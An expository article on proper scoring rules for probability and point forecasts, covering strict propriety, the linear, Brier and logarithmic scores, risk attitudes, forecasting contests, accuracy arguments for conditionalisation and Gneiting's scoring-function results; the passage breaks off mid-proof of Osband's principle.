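# Scoring rules with a single maximum at the correct prediction, and how the shape of the score affects incentives

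## Scores, forecasts and what counts as correct

A scoring rule, or score, is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number. Meteorologists use scores to grade rain forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe. Public forecasting tournaments also use them to rank entrants. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

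Anyone whose pay or reputation depends on a score has a reason to work out which forecast will score best, and that may differ from the forecast they believe. Many arguments about what such a person will say rely only on the score being highest at the correct prediction and nowhere else. But "correct" can mean two things here, and a score can peak at the correct prediction in one sense but not in the other.

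Suppose a newspaper asks a forecaster for the chance of rain tomorrow, and she answers 0.7. That answer is her report, written p. The outcome is whether it rains, and the score is the number she receives once the outcome is known. Her belief, written q, is the probability she holds, which nobody else can observe. She may report 0.7 because she believes it, or because she has worked out that it will score better than her true belief.

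When there are only two outcomes, one probability is enough, since a 0.7 chance of rain means a 0.3 chance of no rain. With more outcomes, such as snow, rain and dry, the report and the belief are each a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Forecasts that give a single quantity, such as a temperature, need a different kind of score.

### Three scores for one forecast

The linear score is the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of that probability. The Brier score, which many authors call the quadratic score, is minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome x, with x = 1 for rain and x = 0 for no rain. A report of 0.7 earns the following scores:

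| Score | Formula | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln(probability of what happened) | ln 0.7 ≈ −0.357 | ln 0.3 ≈ −1.204 |
| Brier | −(x − p)² | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| Linear | probability of what happened | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Negative scores are not a problem, because the forecaster only cares how the score for one report compares with the score for another. Adding a constant to a score, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which report is best. The Brier score has several versions that differ only in these ways, so a forecaster has no reason to change her report when she moves between them. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sums the squared error over every possible outcome, as Brier did, so a report of 0.7 earns −0.18 or −0.98, double the figures above. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions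 with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) adds 1 to those scores, giving 0.82 or 0.02.

Authors also use different signs for scores. Waghmare and Ziegel treat a score as a penalty to minimize, and say that most recent work does the same, while Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a reward. Below, higher scores are better, and penalties from the literature are given a minus sign.

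### Two meanings of "correct"

Both meanings of "correct" appear in the paper that gave the Brier score its name. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) defines perfect forecasting as putting a probability of 1 on the event that then happens, so a report is correct in this first sense when it equals the outcome. Forecasters can rarely do that, and Brier wanted them otherwise to state unbiased estimates of each probability. A report that equals the probability the forecaster believes is correct in the second sense, so a 0.7 forecast of rain can be correct even if the day turns out dry.

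Each meaning has its own condition on the score. Write S(p, i) for the score of report p when outcome i happens, and eᵢ for the report that gives probability 1 to outcome i. A score has its maximum at the outcome if

S(eᵢ, i) > S(p, i) for every outcome i and every report p other than eᵢ.

All three scores meet this condition. If it rains, a report of 1 gets 0 on the logarithmic and Brier scores and 1 on the linear score, and any lower report gets less. If it stays dry, a report of 0 gets those same scores, and any higher report gets less.

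The condition for the second meaning needs an average, because the forecaster has to choose her report before she knows the outcome. Her expected score is the score under each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome:

S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i).

In the rain case this is q times the score under rain plus (1 − q) times the score under no rain. A score is strictly proper if

S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every belief q and every report p other than q.

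This means that a forecaster expects a higher score from reporting her belief than from any other report, whatever she believes. If the condition holds with ≥ in place of >, the score is proper, and the honest report has an expected score at least as high as any other but may tie. Gneiting and Raftery give the zero-one score as an example of a tie. The score is 1 if the outcome to which the report gave the highest probability happens, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 then expects a score of 0.7 from any report above one half, so her honest report ties with all the others in that range.

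Under a strictly proper score, the honest report has the highest expected score before the outcome is known, but a bolder report will always look better in hindsight. If the forecaster honestly reports a 0.7 chance of rain, the Brier score gives her −0.09 if it rains, whereas a report of 1 would have earned 0. If it stays dry, a report of 0 would have scored better than hers.

Strict propriety includes the first condition as a special case. If a forecaster is certain of rain, her expected score is her score when it rains, and under strict propriety only a reported probability of 1 maximizes it. The first condition does not imply strict propriety, and the linear score is the standard counterexample.

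### Where the two conditions part

Take a forecaster who believes 0.7 and faces the linear score. If she reports p, she earns p with probability 0.7 and 1 − p with probability 0.3, so

S(p, 0.7) = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p of rain and scores p if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, her expected score is 0.3 + 0.4p, which rises all the way to p = 1. She scores 0.58 on average if she reports her true belief and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of rain. For a general belief q, the slope is 2q − 1, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting 1 if she thinks rain more likely than not and 0 if she thinks it less likely than not. If her belief is exactly one half, every report has the same expected score. A reader of these forecasts would learn only which side of one half her belief was on.

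Now put the Brier score through the same exercise, with a general belief q:

S(p, q) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p².

Differentiating with respect to the report p gives

2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p).

The derivative is positive when the report p is below the belief q, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is above q. The expected score therefore rises until p reaches q and then falls, so someone with a belief of 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7. The expected logarithmic score also peaks at p = q, because its derivative, (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), changes sign there too.

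For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected scores of four possible reports are these.

| Report | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The bottom right entry comes from the 0.3 chance of a dry day, on which the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The linear score has intuitive appeal, as Gneiting and Raftery concede, and its fault also turns up in less obvious places. They discuss a criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models, which amounts to the score −(μ − x)² − σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the forecast distribution and x is the value that occurs. A forecast that puts all its probability on x scores zero, and every other forecast scores below zero, so this score has its only maximum at the outcome. But a forecaster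 whose belief has variance v expects −2v if she reports it honestly and −v if she claims to be certain the outcome will equal her mean, so she will hide her uncertainty. In the rain case, with the outcome coded as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, the variance is p(1 − p), and the criterion simplifies to p − 1 for rain and −p for no rain, which is the linear score minus 1.

The linear score also rewards overconfidence when the quantity can take any value. The forecast is then a density curve, and the score is the height of the curve at the value that occurs. Gneiting and Raftery consider a forecaster whose belief is the standard bell curve. If she reports that curve, her expected score is about 0.28. If she instead reports a flat density between −0.5 and 0.5, her expected score is about 0.38, even though she thinks the value is more likely to fall outside that range than inside it.

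### Global and local maxima

A global maximum is a point where a function is at least as high as it is anywhere else. A local maximum is a point where it is at least as high as it is nearby. If a score is "highest at the correct prediction and nowhere else", it has its global maximum there and no other report scores as high, but it may still have lower peaks elsewhere.

The distinction matters for the method used above, since a zero derivative only identifies a candidate for the maximum. A score equal to the square of the probability given to whatever happened also has its only maximum at the outcome. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.7p² + 0.3(1 − p)², and its derivative, 2p − 0.6, is zero at p = 0.3. That is the worst possible report, with an expected score of 0.21. The expected score rises in both directions from there, to a local maximum of 0.3 at a report of 0 and the global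 maximum of 0.7 at a report of 1. A forecaster who started at 0.2 and improved her report by small steps would finish at 0, predicting with certainty a dry day that she thinks unlikely. The Brier score avoids this problem because the sign of q − p gives the direction of improvement from every starting point.

### Why the expected score

All of this assumes that the forecaster picks the report with the highest expected score. Some such assumption is needed because she cannot maximise the score itself, which depends on weather she has not seen. A rational person is usually assumed to maximise the expected score under her own beliefs instead. If her probabilities are right, this is also roughly what she will average over many similar forecasts.

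The assumption becomes more demanding when the score is money. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, describes economists as viewing a proper scoring rule as an incentive device for rational, risk-neutral forecasters, who care only about the average payment and not about its spread. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) calls risk neutrality the implicit assumption behind proper scoring rules. Suppose the newspaper pays 1 − (x − p)² dollars, which is the Brier score plus a dollar, and the forecaster values money by its square root, so each extra cent matters less to her than the last. If her belief is 0.7, she does best to report about 0.65, because the lower figure narrows the gap between her two possible payments. The score is still strictly proper, but she isn't maximising it, and results about strict propriety apply to her only if the score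 measures what she values.

### Origins

The subject began with weather forecasters gaming their scores. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that a forecaster often finds it easier to analyse how different forecasts would affect his verification score than to analyse the weather, and so ends up "hedging" or "playing the system". In his worked example, it rains on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who has to give the same probability every time does best by saying 0.3, which scores −0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. Saying 0.2 scores −0.44, and by the same formula ruling out rain every time scores −0.60. The calculation is the same as in the last few pages, but with observed frequencies in place of beliefs. Colleagues at the Bureau tried the score on experimental rain forecasts, and Brier attributed some of their initial criticism to disillusionment at how rarely they could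 predict rain with confidence.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of propriety back at least to I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state the condition clearly, in 1956. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as finding a rule for paying a weatherman, based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, that gets him to state the probabilities he really holds. McCarthy added that Gleason had found an error in the paper affecting the case of two possible weathers, but that he himself had lost interest before he understood the issue.

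In 1971 Leonard Savage made scores part of the foundations of subjective probability, the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) used the mathematics of convex functions to extend McCarthy's description of which scores are proper.

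## What the position of the maximum settles by itself

Suppose the forecaster already knows that it will rain. She will give whichever report scores highest when it rains, so her choice depends only on where the maximum is. If two scores have their only maximum at the same report, she will give that report under both, however much the scores differ elsewhere.

Take three scores with very different shapes. The Brier score is smooth and flattens out as the report approaches the outcome. The absolute score, −|x − p|, climbs at a constant rate to a sharp point (it is the linear score minus 1). A spike score pays 1 if the report equals the outcome and 0 otherwise. If it rains, they give these numbers:

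| Report | Brier | Absolute | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.0001 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

She reports 1 under all three because she can work out the maximum directly. The spike would not help someone who had to find the best report by trial and error, because it gives 0.2 and 0.99 the same score.

If the forecaster is unsure about the rain, the three scores no longer all lead her to the same report. When she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, only the Brier score leads her to report 0.7. The absolute score, like the linear score, gives her the highest expected score for reporting 1. The spike does too, because she expects 0.7 from a report of 1, 0.3 from a report of 0, and 0 from any report in between.

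The same argument applies to the expected score when the scoring rule is strictly proper. Every such rule leads the forecaster to the same honest report, provided she is free to report her belief. If the newspaper only prints 0.5 or 0.9, a forecaster who believes 0.7 is indifferent between them under the Brier score but prefers 0.5 under the logarithmic score, so her choice also depends on the shape of the curve away from its maximum.

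### Updating on evidence

The same reasoning applies to how people should update their beliefs. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and the full set of a person's credences a credence function. Someone conditionalises if, on learning E, she sets her credence in each claim A to her old credence in A given E, which is her old credence in "A and E" divided by her old credence in E. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argued that this updating rule has the highest expected accuracy. They measured accuracy by scoring the credence function, which takes the place of the report.

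Say the forecaster will look at a barometer before she settles on a probability of rain. She thinks it equally likely to be rising or falling, and gives rain a 0.8 chance if it is falling and a 0.2 chance if it is rising. Here are four plans she could make, with the expected score of each:

| Credence in rain if falling / if rising | Brier | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 (ignore the barometer) | −0.25 | 0.50 |
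| 0.8 / 0.2 (conditionalise) | −0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | −0.17 | 0.74 |
| 1 / 0 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Conditionalising does best under the Brier score. Under the linear score she would do better to jump to certainty, whichever way the barometer moves.

This short proof is close to the one in Pettigrew's lecture notes, *Bayesian epistemology III* (2012). Her current credences are c, and w is a possible state of the world. She knows that exactly one of the propositions E₁, …, Eₙ is true, and she will learn which. A plan R assigns a new credence function R(Eᵢ) to each Eᵢ, and A(r, w) is the accuracy of credence function r in state w.

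1. Her expected accuracy under plan R is Σᵢ Σ c(w) A(R(Eᵢ), w), where the inner sum runs over the states in which Eᵢ is true.
2. In those states c(w) = c(Eᵢ) c(w | Eᵢ), so the total equals Σᵢ c(Eᵢ) × [Σ c(w | Eᵢ) A(R(Eᵢ), w)].
3. The bracket is the expected score of the report R(Eᵢ) for someone whose belief is c(· | Eᵢ). By strict propriety, it is highest when R(Eᵢ) equals c(· | Eᵢ), and only then.
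4. The weights c(Eᵢ) are the same for every plan. The total is therefore highest when every bracket with a positive weight is highest, which means that she conditionalises.

Only step 3 uses strict propriety; the other steps hold for any score. The linear score fails at step 3, because someone with a credence of 0.8 expects a better score from 1 than from 0.8. If the score were proper but not strictly proper, conditionalising would still do as well as any other plan, but some plans might tie with it.

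Greaves and Wallace's main theorem doesn't assume propriety, as Schoenfield (2017) notes in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*. It supports quasi-conditionalisation, in which you work out the conditional credences and then adopt whichever credences have the highest expected score, calculated with those conditional credences. With the barometer and the linear score, this means jumping to certainty. Conditionalisation follows once Greaves and Wallace add strict propriety.

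In 1976, Peter Brown gave a similar argument about practical decisions without an assumption like strict propriety. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains why he didn't need one. Brown supposed that a person will later choose the action that is best according to her new credences, so the action she chooses using conditional credences is automatically best according to those credences. The accuracy argument has to assume that a credence function has the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated with that same function, because nothing guarantees this.

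The proof requires nothing else of the score. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* that Greaves and Wallace need neither continuity nor additivity, the requirement that a credence function's inaccuracy be the sum of the inaccuracies of its individual credences. He adds that their result covers a very specific case, in which a person knows beforehand which propositions she might learn and knows that she will learn each if and only if it is true.

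Schoenfield argues that a rational person may well not be in that position. Someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without her hearing about it. Suppose she gives rain a 0.5 chance, and thinks she has a 0.6 chance of hearing about it if it is raining. If she hears nothing, she has learned nothing about Singapore to conditionalise on, and her credence stays at 0.5. But the silence is some evidence against rain, and a plan to drop to 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 has a higher expected Brier score, −0.143 against −0.175. This problem does not come from the shape of the score. Schoenfield proves that the best plan in general is to conditionalise on the fact that one learned what one did. The possible answers to "what did I learn?" never overlap, so step 3 works as before with those answers in place of E₁, …, Eₙ.

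The standard arguments for conditionalisation also assume that a plan specifies a single response to each piece of evidence. In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) calls this assumption Deterministic Updating. The argument above can easily do without it, because a plan that picks at random among several responses has an expected score that is an average of theirs, and none of them has a higher expected score than conditionalising.

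### A strictly proper score that jumps

A strictly proper score need not be continuous, so a tiny change in the report can make the score jump.

For a yes-or-no event, any strictly convex function G, meaning one whose graph curves upwards throughout, gives a strictly proper score. Write G′(p) for the slope of G at p, and set

S(p, rain) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, dry) = G(p) − pG′(p).

The expected score for belief q is then G(p) + (q − p)G′(p), which is the height at q of the tangent to the graph of G at p. Because G is strictly convex, the tangent lies below the graph everywhere except at p, so the expected score reaches G(q) only if p = q.

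Now take G(p) = p² + |p − ½|. It is strictly convex because p² is, and it has a corner at one half. Above one half G is p² + p − ½, with slope 2p + 1. Below one half it is p² − p + ½, with slope 2p − 1. At the corner any slope between 0 and 2 gives a line that stays below the graph, and the middle value, 1, will do. The formulas then give

| Report | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| p below ½ | −p² + 2p − ½ | −p² + ½ |
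| p = ½ | ¾ | −¼ |
| p above ½ | −p² + 2p + ½ | −p² − ½ |

As the report rises past one half, the score for rain jumps from just under ¼ to just over 1¼, and the score for a dry day drops from about ¼ to about −¾.

The score is easier to understand as a sum of two parts. Since −p² + 2p equals 1 − (1 − p)², one part is the Brier score plus a point whenever it rains, which the forecaster receives whatever she reports. The other is a bet at even odds: she gains half a point if her report was on the right side of one half and loses half a point if it was on the wrong side. Her expected score is

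q² − (p − q)² + (q − ½) for reports above one half, and

q² − (p − q)² − (q − ½) for reports below it.

The last term is zero at exactly one half. The squared term is largest only at p = q, and the bet has its highest expected score when the report is on the same side of one half as her belief, so an honest report maximises both. If her belief is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.69 from an honest report, 0.65 from a report just above one half, and 0.25 from one just below.

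So neither honest reporting nor the Greaves and Wallace theorem depends on continuity, though some arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability do assume it. The jump does increase the expected loss from some mistakes, but a forecaster who always chooses the report with the highest expected score never makes them. One who believes 0.51 but carelessly reports 0.49 expects to lose 0.0204 points, compared with 0.0004 under the Brier score.

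### Transforming the score

Strict propriety makes a forecaster honest only if she maximises her expected score, her forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, and she has no other stake in what she says, such as a payment from an umbrella seller. The first assumption is the easiest to test.

Suppose the newspaper changes its payments by applying an increasing function to the score. If she knows it will rain, her best report stays the same, because the report with the highest score still earns the most. The maximum therefore stays at the outcome under any such change. The rule may stop being strictly proper, though, because when she is uncertain she averages the transformed scores, and that average can peak at a report other than her true belief.

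Applying an increasing function to a strictly proper score can change which report has the highest expected score. For example, the exponential function turns the logarithmic score, ln(p), into the linear score, p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Both scores rank the possible reports in the same order once the outcome is known. But if she believes an event has a probability of 0.7, her best report is 0.7 under the logarithmic score and 1 under the linear score.

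A forecaster who values money non-linearly applies a transformation of this kind herself. Suppose the newspaper again pays 1 − (x − p)² dollars, and let u(m) be the value she places on m dollars. She receives a = 1 − (1 − p)² if it rains and b = 1 − p² if it doesn't. Setting the derivative of her expected value, qu(a) + (1 − q)u(b), to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × u′(a)/u′(b),

where u′ is the value of one more dollar. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, the last ratio is 1 and she reports her belief. If extra dollars matter less to her the more she has, she shades her report towards one half, because the likelier outcome is also the one in which she is better paid. That is why the forecaster who valued money by its square root reported about 0.65 when she believed 0.7.

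A taste for risk moves her report in the opposite direction. If her utility is the square of the payment, her best report is 3q − 1 for beliefs q between one third and two thirds, so she reports 0.8 when she believes 0.6. She reports a probability of 1 for rain when her belief is above two thirds, and 0 when it is below one third.

### Contests that reward only the top score

Contests can lead people to seek risk when they otherwise wouldn't. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe that organisations outside experimental laboratories rarely pay forecasters their proper scores directly. Most rank the forecasters and reward those at the top. In their model, several forecasters simultaneously give probabilities for one or more yes-or-no events, and the organiser picks one winner. Each forecaster cares only about her chance of being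 picked, so losing narrowly is as bad as losing heavily.

Their example has two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and another who believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has probability 0.2. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has probability 0.8. Her expected Brier score falls from −0.16 to −0.1825, but her chance of winning is four times as high. Her rival can reason the same way and report an even higher probability.

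Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can make honesty strictly best, whatever formula it uses to rank people. With a single event and the other forecasters' reports held fixed, any report a forecaster gives either wins or loses if the event happens, and either wins or loses if it doesn't, so there are only four possible patterns. She can choose from infinitely many reports, so many of them must share a pattern, and an honest report can't always beat every alternative. More events allow more patterns, but still finitely many. The theorem only shows that honesty will sometimes tie with another report. The stronger pull towards extreme reports comes from choosing the person with the highest score as the winner.

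People do respond to this incentive. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, find the same incentive in Metaculus tournaments that pay the top few places.

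Sempere and Lawsen also describe a way to improve a ranking without misreporting. If a platform ranks people by their average Brier score and lets them choose their questions, a forecaster averaging −0.09 should answer only where she thinks the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. An honest answer to a less certain question has an expected score below −0.09, so it tends to lower her average even if she knows the exact probability. Strict propriety makes honest reporting optimal on each question she answers, but it doesn't determine which questions she should answer.

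### Does honesty win in the long run?

Honest forecasting is not always the best strategy in the usual kind of contest, in which the highest total quadratic score wins, even when there are many events. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows this in the first formal analysis of the question. The common argument for honesty is that luck matters less as the number of events grows, so a forecaster's best hope in a long contest is to be accurate. The statistician David Aldous, for example, wrote in 2019 that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'".

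In the model, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others do not. Each event is the toss of a biased coin, and the direction of the bias is random, so the uninformed forecasters always put the probability at one half. Suppose there is a single toss and one rival. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed forecaster claims that the likelier side is certain, and her rival picks 0 or 1 at random. If the likelier side has probability 0.9, the rival still wins 30% of the time.

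In a long contest the informed forecaster has the opposite incentive. She expects to finish well ahead, so she wants to protect her lead by moving her reports towards one half, which Monroe and colleagues call hedging.

The arithmetic is simple if her rivals report one half throughout. Let each coin have a 0.1 chance of landing on its unlikely side, and let f be the share of tosses that do. If she gives the unlikely side probability r each time, her average squared error is f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = r² + f(1 − 2r). Theirs is always ¼. For r below one half, hers is smaller whenever

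f < (½ + r)/2.

A forecaster who honestly reports r = 0.1 wins as long as fewer than 30% of the tosses are surprises. If she hedges by reporting 0.3 instead, she wins as long as fewer than 40% are. She therefore wins every contest she would have won by reporting honestly, and some she would have lost.

Monroe and colleagues prove that this still works when everyone else is only roughly honest. With this bias and at least 32 events, shifting every report by 0.2 beats any strategy whose reports are typically within 0.04 of her beliefs. So the contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is honest to that standard, however many events there are.

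The gain from hedging can be tiny, though. With 32 events and rivals at exactly one half, the honest forecaster loses about one contest in 1,200, and hedging cuts that to about one in 180,000. Both rates fall as events are added. A strict maximiser hedges anyway, because only the position of the maximum matters to her, but a real forecaster might not bother. Monroe and colleagues think it rare for one person to be that far ahead.

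They also show that two forecasters will report approximately honestly if each is unsure what the other will report and how the events will turn out, and each puts her own chance of winning at roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Under these conditions, neither will report a probability far from the one she believes for any event.

A single event can change the gap between their totals by at most one point, and over that range her chance of winning is nearly a straight-line function of her score on the event. If it were exactly straight, maximising her chance of winning would be the same as maximising her expected score. Now suppose it differs from a line of slope β by at most ε. A report that differs from her belief by d lowers her expected quadratic score by d². This lowers her chance of winning by βd² along the line, and deviations from the line can offset at most 2ε of that. So if she maximises her chance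 of winning, her report is within √(2ε/β) of her belief. This bound depends on the d² loss from a misreport, so to show that she is approximately honest, we need to know something about the shape of the score as well as where its maximum lies.

The bound shrinks slowly, like one over the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes sixteen times as many events. It also requires the contest to stay close. If one forecaster is even slightly better, a long enough contest will separate them, and the conditions will fail. With more than two strong entrants, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect the incentive to report extreme probabilities to return. They conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins a long contest, even when the probabilities she submits are far from what she believes.

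## Uncertain outcomes and the forecast each score rewards

Many forecasts are single numbers, such as tomorrow's high temperature or next year's sales. The forecaster may have a probability in mind for every possible outcome, but she has to summarize them in one number, x. A scoring function is a formula S(x, y) that rates x against the outcome y.

A forecaster who knows the outcome y will report it under any score that is highest when the forecast x equals y. If she doesn't know y, she has to average the scores x would earn under each possible outcome. Because x will miss most of those outcomes, her average depends on how the score treats incorrect forecasts.

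Suppose an umbrella seller thinks he will sell 0, 3 or 10 umbrellas tomorrow, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. He has to forecast his sales, and his score could take any of the three shapes compared in the last section, which all peak at the outcome: the spike, which pays only for an exact hit, the absolute error, −|x − y|, or the squared error, −(x − y)². His expected scores are these:

| Report | Exact hit | Absolute error | Squared error |
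|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −3.9 | −32.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −3.3 | −18.3 |
| 3.9 | 0 | −3.66 | −17.49 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −6.1 | −54.7 |

Under the exact-hit score only the chance of being exactly right matters, so he should report 0, the most probable outcome, or mode.

Under absolute error, raising his report slightly improves his score if sales turn out higher than the report and worsens it by the same amount if they don't. At 0, the chance of higher sales is 0.6, so he should raise his report. At 3, that chance drops to 0.3, so he should stop. His best report is 3, the median, which has no more than half of the probability on either side of it.

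Squared error gives large misses more weight. The score's slope with respect to the report x is 2(y − x), where y is the outcome, so distant outcomes affect the best report more than near ones. The expected slope is 2(3.9 − x), which is zero at the mean, 3.9. His expected score is highest there, even though he can't sell 3.9 umbrellas. If his best day brought 100 sales instead of 10, the mean would rise to 30.9, but the median and mode would not change.

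The rain forecasts fit the same pattern. If rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, the mean is the probability of rain, and the Brier score, which is squared error, rewards reporting it. The median is 1 whenever rain is more likely than not, which is why the linear score rewarded a forecast of 100%.

A scoring function is consistent for a feature of the forecaster's belief, such as the mean, if reporting that feature maximises her expected score whatever she believes. It is strictly consistent if no other report does as well. For example, negative squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, provided the belief has a finite variance. A consistent scoring function also gives a proper score for full probability forecasts if it is applied to the feature of the reported distribution. With negative squared error, this means scoring the distribution's mean. The resulting score isn't strictly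 proper, because all distributions with the same mean get the same score.

### A pessimist beats a statistician

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, used a simulation to show what happens when nobody matches the score to the forecast. Three forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset one day ahead. Each day's value is the square of a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's variance, σ², is 0.20 times the previous day's value, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.05. Large values therefore tend to follow large values, and the variance averages 1 in the long run.

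The statistician knows how the process works and what today's σ² is, so she forecasts σ², the true mean of the day's value. The optimist forecasts 5 and the pessimist 0.05 every day, regardless of the market.

Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each of them in four ways. Two were squared and absolute error. The third, absolute percentage error, divides the size of the miss by the outcome, and the fourth, relative error, divides it by the forecast. He then added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows exactly what the statistician knows but also looks up the scoring function and reports whatever number has the best expected score. With Gneiting's penalties turned into negative scores, the averages were:

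| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | −5.07 | −0.97 | −258,000 | −0.97 |
| Optimist | −22.73 | −4.35 | −1,396,000 | −0.87 |
| Pessimist | −7.61 | −0.96 | −14,000 | −19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | −5.07 | −0.86 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

The statistician beats both the optimist and the pessimist only on squared error. She ties with Mr. Bayes on that score because she reports the mean, which is the forecast squared error rewards.

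On absolute error, the pessimist scores slightly better than the forecaster who knows the true variance. The asset's value is below σ² on about 68% of days, and a minority of very high days pull the mean up. Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which is only 0.455σ², so her forecast is more than double the best one. When σ² is 1, his forecast is 0.405 below the median and hers is 0.545 above it. His lead is only 0.01, but someone who says 0.05 every day shouldn't even be level with someone who knows the true variance.

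Absolute percentage error penalizes high forecasts much more than low ones. A forecast of zero would be off by 100% every day, and a positive forecast below the outcome is off by less. But a forecast above the outcome can be off by any percentage, and this asset's value is often close to zero. On those days the penalty is roughly proportional to the forecast, so the optimist, whose forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, has an average penalty about 100 times as large. The expected penalty is infinite for every positive forecast. Gneiting advises reporting some tiny positive number, and Mr. Bayes reports 10⁻¹⁰.

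Relative error has the opposite bias. Because the miss is divided by the forecast, the penalty for an overestimate is at most 1, while the penalty for an underestimate has no upper limit. For the two forecasters who never change their number, relative error is absolute error divided by that number: 4.35/5 = 0.87 for the optimist, and 0.96/0.05 ≈ 19.2 for the pessimist. The best report is 2.366σ², the median of the distribution obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by its size and rescaling so that the total is 1.

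The statistician forecast the mean, but three of the four scores reward forecasting some other quantity, so her results on them don't show that she forecasts badly. Businesses can create the same mismatch when they ask for "a forecast" and grade it by percentage error. In three surveys that Gneiting collected, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. He warns that this measure tends to favour severe underforecasts.

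### How far do continuity and smoothness narrow things down?

Gneiting lists three conditions that a scoring function may meet. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, they are:

- S0: the score is never above zero, and it is zero when the report equals the outcome.
- S1: the score is continuous in the report.
- S2: the score has a slope in the report, and the slope varies continuously, except perhaps where the report equals the outcome.

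S0 is slightly weaker than requiring a single maximum at the outcome, because it allows ties. Setting the maximum to zero is only a convention, since subtracting the maximum score doesn't change which report is best.

All four scores in the simulation meet all three conditions for positive quantities, yet each rewards a different forecast. So knowing that a score peaks at the outcome, and is continuous and smooth everywhere else, isn't enough to determine the best forecast to report under uncertainty.

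The conditions become useful once we also know which feature the score is consistent for. A theorem of Savage's from 1971, as Gneiting states it, says that a score meeting S0, S1 and S2 is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x) − φ(y)

for some convex function φ. Statisticians call this a Bregman function, though they usually write it as a penalty. The first two terms give the height at y of the tangent to φ at x, as in the construction of proper scores in the last section. If φ(x) = x², the formula reduces to −(x − y)².

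Such a score rewards reporting the mean for the same reason the earlier construction rewarded honesty. If the mean of the forecaster's belief is m, her expected score is the height at m of the tangent to φ at her report, minus the expected value of φ(y), which her report can't affect. That height is greatest when she reports m, and if φ is strictly convex, every other report gives a lower height.

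The proof that no other smooth score works uses a method that Gneiting calls Osband's principle, after Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis. It relies on beliefs with just two possible outcomes. S₁(x, y) denotes the slope of the score with respect to the report x.

1. Pick a report x, an outcome a below it and an outcome b above it. Choose the probability p of a so that the mean is exactly x. Then p(a − x) + (1 − p)(b − x) = 0.
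2. Since the score is consistent for the mean, x maximises the expected score. By S2 the expected score has a slope there, and at a maximum the slope is zero: p S₁(x, a) + (1 − p) S₁(x, b) = 0.
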